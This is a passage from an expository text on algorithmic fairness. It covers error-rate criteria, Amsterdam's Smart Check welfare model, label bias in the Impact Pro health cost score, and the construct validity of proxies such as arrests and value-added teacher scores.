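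The separate thresholds also imply a judgement about how bad each mistake is. In the emergency department example, a threshold of 10 percent meant that missing a patient was nine times as bad as a needless look. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 1.5 percent means that a missed case is as bad as about 66 needless tests. With the thresholds that equalise false negative rates, the figure is 110 for white patients and 39 for Asian patients, so a missed case counts as nearly three times as serious when the patient is white, which probably no one would choose deliberately.

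Leaving race out of the model, another common constraint, also does harm here, because the model then underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for white patients. Nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test, and about 9 percent of white patients would have an unnecessary one.

Goel and colleagues also simulate a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. Black residents live further away on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money where it prevents the most missed hearings gets 730 more people to court, with about 30 percent of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides gets 710 more people to court. The researchers think reasonable people could prefer either allocation, and they do not claim that the best average result should always win.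 Diabetes screening does not force this choice, because the health system could afford to test everyone.

### The case for equal error rates

The diabetes example assumes that a missed case is equally bad whoever the patient is. Defenders of error-rate criteria can deny that this is true in general. Weerts and colleagues consider a lender whose female applicants default more often because of past injustice. If the lender uses one threshold for everyone, it is more likely to refuse women who would have repaid than men who would have repaid. If a wrongful refusal does more harm to people already held back by injustice, the lender has a moral reason to use a more lenient threshold for them. By the same reasoning, a constraint that favoured white patients in diabetes screening would have no justification.

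It also matters whether a policy's mistakes fall on the people it was meant to benefit. A needless test burdens a patient whom the policy was meant to help, but a court that wrongly detains a defendant harms that defendant for the sake of other people's safety. The defendant may reasonably object if such mistakes fall more heavily on one race, even when the policy prevents the most harm overall.

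Before the diabetes study, Hardt and colleagues defended their criteria mainly by the incentives they create. Suppose a score is nearly useless for some small group. A lender interested only in profit can refuse most of the group and has little reason to collect better data. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of repayers in that group as in others. With a poor score, that means accepting more defaulters, so the lender loses money until it improves the score. Error-rate balance creates a stronger incentive, because the lender must treat all its customers as inaccurately as it treats the group it understands least. Hardt and colleagues wrote that this moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the group to the decision-maker.

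This argument is stronger for banks than for hospitals. It holds only if better data are available and the institution bears the burden until it gets them. In medical screening, patients would bear much of that burden. Even in Hardt and colleagues' credit data, error-rate balance made loans slightly harder to get for people of every race who would repay them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested one of these constraints on real welfare applicants. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out applications that warranted investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of their investigations of applicants found nothing wrong, and the city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them justified.

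According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, but not gender, nationality or age. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates asked the city to stop. They argued that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that no fairness criterion could have met.

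The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number in the group. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Its report, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives figures for the original model that show how much depended on this choice.

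| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, and the other rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply base rates of about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants, so the criteria were bound to conflict. The city's criterion also had a weakness. If the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants had fallen to the Dutch level of 13.7 percent, the model would still have flagged 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones.

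To enforce its criterion, the city reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. Among those who had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and wrongdoing that the model could learn from the data. Unlike the thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, reweighting uses nationality only in training, not in each decision. That difference matters in the Netherlands because equal-treatment law there allows protected characteristics to be an explicit factor in decisions only in a few exceptional cases (Weerts, 2026, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*).

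On test data, the original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as other applicants. After the reweighting, the two groups had nearly the same false positive share. Other gaps grew, including the gap in how often a flag was wrong and the gap between parents and other applicants. A more accurate model can shrink several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

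In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost every sensitive characteristic. It then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in mid-2023. This time the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The original model had shown the opposite bias in both cases. The new model also led to more investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted them.

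The extra flags probably came from a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports found no simple explanation for the reversed bias. Some of it may have been chance, because there were so few applications.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later told the city council that such a biased result would have been very difficult to justify. The project manager had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the first screening, although the city's analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

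## Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Amsterdam used the results of past investigations to count its model's errors. If investigators had been more inclined to find fault with one group than another, the groups could have had equal shares of recorded errors but unequal shares of real ones. The city had no better record to check against, but researchers who studied an American health score did, so they could measure how far the score's target departed from what it was meant to represent.

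Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra-care programmes, which give people with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers did not name the product, but Government Technology, in *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division.

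Outsiders who suspect that a commercial score is biased usually have to guess why. But Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, target and values of the score they studied, along with detailed records of what happened to the patients afterwards.

### The score and the programme

The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. They included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All were insured, most by commercial insurers and the rest by Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65.

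The score predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, which listed the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but it did not use race.

The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent their primary care doctors background information and asked them to consider the programme, but it did not do this for patients below the 55th percentile.

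### Two audits of one score

Obermeyer and colleagues knew that no score can meet every fairness criterion, so they picked calibration within groups, which was closest to how the hospital used this score. For outcomes that are quantities, it requires Black and white patients with the same score R to have the same average outcome Y:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

They ran the test with spending as the outcome and then with health, which they measured mainly by the number of chronic conditions a patient had that year.

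| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients cost only 3 or 4 percent more than white patients with the same score, so an auditor who compared the score with cost, its own target, would have passed it. But at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. At a given score they also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, poorer kidney function and more severe anaemia. Judging by other medical studies, the difference in blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30 percent difference in mortality. Because the programme might have improved the health of the people it enrolled, the researchers also checked that it had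 not noticeably changed these measures.

To see how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The second figure is less certain than the first. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides by Mullainathan, describes the same simulation but reports a rise from 17.7 to 36.1 percent, so the result must depend on details of the analysis. In both versions the Black share at least doubles. The swaps also relied on the number of conditions patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance.

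### Why an accurate score was biased

Black patients at the hospital cost more than white patients on average, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. They had less surgery and fewer visits to specialists, but more emergency care and dialysis.

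Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty accounts for some of it, since poor people may live far from a clinic, have no car, or be unable to leave work or children. Discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of them may also contribute. In a trial in Oakland, California, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and those who saw Black doctors accepted considerably more of the recommended preventive care.

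An example with invented numbers shows how lower spending on a group raises the bar for its admission. Suppose that hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,600 on patients in group B. A model predicts everyone's costs exactly, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. Patients in group A reach that threshold with 10,000 / 2,000 = 5 conditions, and patients in group B with 10,000 / 1,600 = 6.25. Someone in group B with 6 conditions costs $9,600 and is turned away, while someone in group A with 5 gets a place, even though the model predicted both costs correctly.

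Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, lecture slides for an economics course at MIT, gives the general form of the problem. Let Y\* be a patient's true need and Ỹ the label that stands in for it. The label can be right on average, so that E[Ỹ] = E[Y\*], and still be too low for one group and too high for the other:

E[Ỹ − Y\* | B] < 0 and E[Ỹ − Y\* | A] > 0.

Need in the example can be measured by what care would cost if both groups had the same access to it, say $1,800 per condition. Recorded costs overstate need by $200 per condition in group A and understate it by $200 in group B. If the groups have the same total number of conditions, these errors cancel, and a check of the overall average would not reveal them.

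They do not cancel among people with the same score. Write e for the label's error, Ỹ − Y\*. If the score is calibrated for the label, patients with score s have the same average label in both groups. Since need is the label minus its error,

E[Y\* | s, B] − E[Y\* | s, A] = E[e | s, A] − E[e | s, B].

At any score, the gap in need between the groups equals the gap in label error. At a score of $10,000, patients in group A have a need of 5 × $1,800 = $9,000, which the label overstates by $1,000. Patients in group B have a need of 6.25 × $1,800 = $11,250, which the label understates by $1,250. Both gaps are $2,250. As with the kidney patient, a more accurate cost model would not help.

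Leaving out race does not help either if other inputs reveal it. In the example, a patient who has 5 conditions and whose care cost $8,000 last year must be in group B, so a model that uses last year's bills can predict lower costs for group B even if group membership is not an input.

Label bias can also perpetuate itself. In one of Autor's examples, borrowers on low incomes pay higher interest because of a poor credit score, and this worsens their credit further. The care programme could create a similar loop. Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, and this spending would add to an enrolled patient's bills in later years.

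### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then tested whether a different target would have reduced the bias. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, leaving out race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. On the other third of the data, they looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

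| Target in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what it was trained to find, but all three did fairly well on every outcome. The share of Black patients among those selected almost doubled between the first row and the last, so a developer who compared only the models' performance might miss how much the choice of target matters. The share in the last row was still well below the 46.5 percent in the simulation, probably in part because a model has to predict who will be ill.

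The hospital's doctors corrected very little of the score's bias, even though most enrolment decisions passed through them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had filled the same places by picking at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health, whatever their score, the figure would have been 29.2 percent. Eligibility rules also limited whom the doctors could enrol.

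After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data on 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance. By one measure, Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training procedure the same. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The experiment used past records, so it did not measure any change in patients' care, but the researchers and the manufacturer planned to build on it in a later version of the product.

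Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label bias can be fixed without new statistical techniques. The remedy here was to change what the algorithm predicted, whereas a fairness constraint, like the ones Hardt and colleagues proposed or Amsterdam tried, would have kept cost as the target and restricted the predictions or decisions based on it. Changing the target worked because the hospital's records contained diagnoses and test results as well as bills. A court that wants to predict crime rather than arrest has no comparable data to switch to.

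### When more information makes decisions worse

Two years before the study of Impact Pro, Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that health data measure both a model's inputs and its outcomes imperfectly. Their example was a model that predicts which emergency patients will have a stroke in the following days. Its strongest predictors included an earlier stroke, as a doctor would expect, but also accidental injury and colon cancer screening, which have no obvious connection with strokes.

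These odd predictors make sense because a stroke enters the records only if the patient seeks help and a doctor orders tests and makes the diagnosis. People who turn up for cancer screening, or who see a doctor after a minor injury, tend to use health care more than others, so any stroke they have is more likely to be recorded. The model had therefore partly learned to predict who goes to the doctor. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to examine for stroke would favour people who already receive a lot of care and overlook some who rarely get any.

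Such predictors still make the model better at predicting recorded strokes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that the usual advice to keep any input that improves accuracy can fail when the target has label bias.

To illustrate their result, suppose that groups A and B have the same number of patients with each number of conditions, and that a model's only input is how many conditions a patient has. Its best prediction is $1,800 per condition for everyone. With a cutoff of $10,000, it admits every patient with 6 conditions (at $10,800) and no patient with 5 (at $9,000), in both groups. If the developers add last year's bills, the model can predict costs exactly, but its decisions get worse because it again admits patients in group A with 5 conditions and rejects patients in group B with 6.

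Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a condition under which leaving out an input is certain to reduce the error on the true outcome. Among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the input's correlation with the true outcome must be zero or have the opposite sign to its correlation with the label. The result assumes that the prediction is linear in the input. Last year's bills meet this condition in the example, because among patients with the same number of health conditions, those with higher bills last year will have higher bills again but are no sicker.

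A more general version shows how an input's benefit and harm add up. Let G be the amount by which an extra input reduces the mean squared error in predicting the label. Let C be the average covariance, among people alike on the other inputs, between the new prediction and the true outcome. The mean squared error on the true outcome then changes by

G − 2C.

If the label is exact, C equals G, so the error falls by G and more information always helps. If C is zero or negative, the error rises by at least G. The error also rises when C is positive but less than half of G, so even an input that is informative about need can do harm if it is much more informative about the label. In the example, patients with 5 conditions have a need of $9,000, which the simpler model predicts exactly. The model with last year's bills predicts $10,000 for those in group A and $8,000 for those in group B, an error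 of $1,000 in each case.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label differs from the truth only by random noise, more information generally helps, as the usual advice assumes. More information can make predictions worse when the added inputs predict the label's errors.

They suspect that neighbourhood is an input of this kind in criminal justice. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. Unless the neighbourhood itself has much effect on crime, that person is then less likely than the other to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood will raise this person's score when it should lower it.

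To test the idea, the researchers used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They trained one model on age, past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district, and another on age and past arrests alone. Nobody knows which of these people committed further offences, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the district improved predictions of crime when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. It made predictions worse when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. A developer has to choose between these assumptions but cannot test them on arrest data.

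Health records allow a more direct test, because they contain a measure of health as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost from data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all 150 available inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described patients' current health, without past costs, age, sex or race. For each model, the researchers counted the selected patients who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

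To protect patients' privacy, the researchers who released the data had replaced the real records with synthetic ones that approximate their patterns. The larger model also differed from Impact Pro in using race. The smaller model dropped past costs, age, sex and race together, so the comparison does not show which of them made the larger model select patients less well. Still, it suggests that a hospital with no alternative to cost as a target could select patients better by giving its model fewer inputs.

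### Objections

One objection is that the enrolment figures came from a single hospital. *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, in Fierce Healthcare, quotes the industry analyst Cynthia Burghard, who asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. She said good practice was to combine several kinds of information when choosing patients. UnitedHealth Group said the score was only one of many elements, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The manufacturer's national data contain the same bias, which largely settles the question about the tool but not the one about its use. Doctors at this hospital barely changed the result, but a hospital that relied less on the score might have done better.

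The study also covered only one product, which its authors call typical. They cite a Society of Actuaries comparison of the ten most widely used tools, which judged all of them by how well they predicted cost. This is good evidence that cost was a standard target in the industry, but weaker evidence about the size of the bias in other tools, which depends on each tool's inputs and on how unequal spending is among the patients it scores. Eight of the largest US health insurers and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings for Scientific American's article *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

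More fundamentally, the study's measure of need also came from medical records, which include a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses, which would make the true gap in health larger than the measured one. But Black patients also had nearly twice as many emergency visits, which produce diagnoses too. Counting conditions ignores their severity. Laboratory results suggest that Black patients' illnesses were also more severe, but doctors order tests only for patients they see. None of these measures shows who would benefit most from the programme, which is a question of construct validity.

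The manufacturer, UnitedHealth Group, defended the model in a statement quoted by Government Technology, saying that the researchers had confirmed it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." Hospitals had a reason to want such a model. Under the contracts covering the patients in the study, the hospital bore some of the financial risk of their care, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that one purpose of the programme was to save money.

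Even so, total cost was probably the wrong target for saving money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs. When they trained a model to predict avoidable cost, the 3 percent of patients it ranked highest accounted for 21.5 percent of all avoidable cost, compared with 18.7 percent for the model trained on total cost. That group also included about 50 percent more Black patients. For the model trained on chronic conditions, the figure was 18.2 percent of avoidable cost, so a hospital could have chosen patients by health instead of total cost and still reached almost as much avoidable cost.

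The defence works only for a buyer that wanted to find the most expensive patients, whether or not their costs could be reduced. For such a buyer the target was correct, so any objection has to be to the goal itself. In *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) argue that debates about fairness should pay more attention to who has the power to choose an algorithm's objective. Here, the developer and its customers had that power, and the patients who would have gained from a different choice had no say.

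### Rules and tools since 2019

New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group in October 2019, within days of the study's publication. They told the company to show that the score did not discriminate or to stop using it, and said that discriminatory results were unlawful in the state even if unintended.

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids health care providers and insurers that receive federal money to discriminate through tools that support decisions about care. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A score like Impact Pro would probably fall under this duty because it uses age and sex. But an organisation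 that looks for bias in a tool's inputs could easily overlook a fault in the tool's target.

Obermeyer told Scientific American that he hoped developers would run basic audits before a product reached patients. Auditors would also have to choose a second outcome to compare with the label in order to catch label bias.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, offer a way to make that comparison early, with little data. Their method, AEquity, trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records. It measures how quickly the errors shrink as the network is trained on more records from each group, and uses this to estimate how many records the network would need for each group. If a label marks similar patients as high-risk in both groups, the two estimates should be about the same.

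The researchers tried this on 1,024 records from the same health cost problem, half from Black patients and half from white patients. Among patients at high risk of high total costs, the estimates differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. Among patients at high risk by number of chronic conditions, the estimates did not clearly differ. The method therefore pointed to the same replacement target that Obermeyer and colleagues had tested, using only 3 percent of the available data and without training a full model for each target.

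AEquity can only choose among labels that someone has already thought of and recorded. It also tests for similarity between groups, not need. A label could pick out equally healthy patients in both groups, and so pass the test, while leaving out the sickest people in each.

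## Testing whether a number measures what it claims to

Obermeyer and colleagues could show that cost was a poor measure of health need because the hospital's records also contained a better measure. Courts have no better record of crime than police files, and employers have no list of who would have been good at a job. Social scientists often face the same problem because they cannot directly observe traits such as intelligence or political ideology. They have ways to check a measurement without knowing the true value, and Jacobs and Wallach adapted these checks for prediction systems.

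### Measurement models

A measurement model states how something observable relates to the construct behind it. Even height needs one. If h is a person's true height, the nth reading is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where εₙ is the error in that reading. With a decent ruler the errors average out, and the mean of many readings approaches h. With heights copied from dating profiles they do not, because men exaggerate more often than women, and by more. Collecting more profiles would not help.

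Socioeconomic status cannot be measured directly. An analyst who uses income to measure it assumes that income and status are the same thing and that the records report income correctly. Either assumption can be wrong. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over monthly periods set by the date they applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and receive a smaller benefit. A reliability check, which tests whether similar inputs give similar results, could have caught this, because the same person in the same job should have the same monthly income whatever day they apply.

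A reliable measure can still be wrong, like a tape measure with its first centimetre missing. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree.

| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content | Does the measure cover everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the construct whose validity is already established? |
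| Discriminant | Does it track other things more closely than it should? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about the construct? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? |

A developer's usual test, on labels held back from training, is not on the list, because it takes the label for granted.

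### Arrest as a measure of crime

The COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years, but courts care about new crimes. Arrest has some face validity as a measure of crime, since people with many arrests have probably committed more offences than people with none.

Its content validity is weaker. Some arrests are mistaken, and most crimes never lead to one. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that victims or others reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police in 2019. In the paper's own data, police made an arrest in about half of the violent offences they knew of. The two figures cover different populations, but together they suggest that roughly one violent crime in five leads to an arrest.

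A low rate would do little harm to a comparison between defendants if it were the same for everyone. Discriminant validity concerns whether the rate is the same. Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent offences that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each offence had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
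|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each city, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's cases with a Black offender and 5 percent of its cases with a white offender. Arrest therefore partly measures how much the police in a given place manage or choose to do.

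On these figures, an accurate predictor of arrest for assault and robbery would probably understate Black defendants' offending relative to that of white defendants. This is awkward for some critics of risk scores. Jacobs and Wallach write that COMPAS, by using arrests, can only make racist policing worse, and Wang and colleagues expect the target to be biased against Black people. The gap would not make the policing fair. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that Black communities have reason to distrust the police and so cooperate less. Their data also exclude unreported crimes.

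For other offences, the error is in the opposite direction. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used national surveys of self-reported offences and estimated that Black men who commit drug offences or drive under the influence are more likely to be arrested than white men who do the same. Applying a single correction for race to all arrests would fix some of these errors and enlarge others.

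### Why two tools can agree and both be wrong

An auditor might test a risk score by comparing it with another company's score. Suppose two people each have a 40 percent chance of committing an assault that comes to the attention of the police, and one lives in Memphis and the other in Nashville. At the arrest rates above, and ignoring wrongful arrests, their chances of arrest are

- 0.40 × 0.26 = 10 percent in Memphis, and
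- 0.40 × 0.54 = 22 percent in Nashville.

If two companies each train a good model on Tennessee arrests, with inputs that reveal where people live, both models will give the second person about twice the first person's score. The models agree because they share a mistake, although their agreement looks like convergent validity. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such comparisons give a false sense of security unless someone has already validated the second measure.

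Victim surveys offer a better comparison because they do not depend on an arrest. Earlier researchers found that the racial make-up of people arrested for four kinds of violent crime roughly matched victims' descriptions of offenders in a national survey. This match, which many people took as a reason to treat violent arrests as a fair measure of violent crime, holds only on average across the country. It can hold despite the difference between Memphis and Nashville, but a court needs a score for one defendant in one place.

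Predictive validity calls for a related fact that did not go into the score. Zilka and colleagues had no complete record of anyone's crimes, so they estimated one. For each offence and each group by age, sex and race, they used

crimes = arrests / arrest rate.

For example, if police made 10 arrests in a group and caught 2 percent of offenders, the group would have committed 500 offences. The researchers assigned the unrecorded offences at random among 10,000 people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, giving a higher chance to those with more arrests for the same offence. They then calculated four risk scores in use and compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age, matching them first on arrests and then on estimated crimes.

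| Tool | Gap when matched on arrests | Gap when matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment | 2.8 points | 10.7 points |

The gaps are percentages of each tool's range, and in every case Black people had the higher scores. An auditor with only arrest records would see the first column and probably conclude that the tools were nearly even-handed. The second column assumes that national arrest rates apply to one Texas county and relies on a guess about who committed the unrecorded crimes. The gap between Black and white people persisted when the researchers varied these assumptions. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, for whom the survey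 data were poor.

Consequential validity includes how courts use the score. Wang and colleagues point out that setting a higher bail because a tool predicts reoffending can make reoffending more likely. Courts also learn about rearrest only for the people they release, so the records cannot show whether the people they detained would have been rearrested.

### Teaching to the test

Many US school districts rate teachers with value-added models, which estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' progress. One widely used system, EVAAS, treats a pupil's test score as

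score = district average + Σ (share of teaching × teacher's effect) + error,

where the sum runs over the pupil's present and past teachers. If the average is 60, last year's teacher had an effect of −1 and this year's has an effect of +3, the model expects a score of 62. It assumes that a teacher is average until pupils' results suggest otherwise.

A teacher's score leaves out any work that the test misses, which is a problem of content validity. Jacobs and Wallach also find signs of poor reliability and poor convergent validity in value-added models. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Sarah Wysocki received a low score despite excellent reviews from the head of the school, colleagues and parents. Both cases come from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. They illustrate the faults but are weak evidence of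 how common those faults are. The evidence on discriminant validity is broader. EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more pupils who were poor, non-white, in special education or learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think it much more likely that the scores reflect the pupils' disadvantages than that good teachers avoid those schools.

All of these faults could exist even if no teacher knew about the scores. Once districts used the scores to allocate resources and dismiss staff, schools began to manipulate them and teachers to teach to the test. Suppose a course has ten topics and the test covers four. While nobody's job depends on the result, teachers have little reason to favour those four, so the score is a reasonable estimate of how well pupils have learned the whole course. A teacher who fears dismissal can raise the score by teaching only those four, and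 pupils then learn nothing about the other six.

This is breakdown under optimization. A study done before the stakes rose might have correctly found that test scores tracked learning well at the time. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) makes the connection to Goodhart's law explicit, listing it and the similar Campbell's law among several of social scientists' names for the feedback between a measure and the world it measures. Consequential validity makes that feedback part of assessing the measure. The idea came from Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, so this part of fairness research reached Goodhart's law through work on school tests.

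### Correcting a label for its errors

Mismatched targets are common well beyond courts and schools. Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible cases of the kind of prediction they criticise, and studied eight important ones. Three showed concrete evidence of a mismatch: a tool that screens reports of child abuse, the health score Impact Pro, and COMPAS. The evidence for the other five was partial or indirect. In hiring, for instance, developers predict how much sales staff will sell, whether flight attendants will stay a year, and how clients will rate tutors, though students' ratings of their teachers are notoriously biased.

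Wang and colleagues accept that social scientists use proxies like these all the time. But social scientists mostly study groups, where some errors cancel out, and this doesn't happen when an employer rejects a single applicant.

Statistical methods can correct for errors in a label if the error rates are known. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this when the decision itself changes the error rates, as it did in the health cost data. Among patients outside the care programme, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37 percent of those who did not have it and missed 39 percent of those who did. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64 and 13 percent. The programme's nurses and extra appointments cost money, so enrolment makes a patient look needier.

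Let α be the label's false positive rate, β its false negative rate, and q a patient's true chance of high need. The chance that the label records high need is

r = (1 − β)q + α(1 − q),

which rearranges to q = (r − α)/(1 − α − β). For a patient outside the programme with r = 49 percent, q is 0.12/0.24, or 50 percent. For an enrolled patient with the same true chance, r would be about 76 percent. A developer who applied one set of error rates to everyone would get at least one of these patients wrong.

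α and β are hard to find because estimating them requires information from outside the label. If doctors can identify some patients who certainly do not have the condition, the share of them with a positive label gives α. β can be estimated in the same way from patients who certainly have it, and a reliable estimate of the true base rate can replace either group.

Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes. In one setting the label missed 40 percent of true cases and produced no false positives.

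| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts the label as it is | 51% |
| Corrects it with estimated error rates | 69% |
| Corrects it with the exact error rates | 74% |
| Trains on the truth | 77% |

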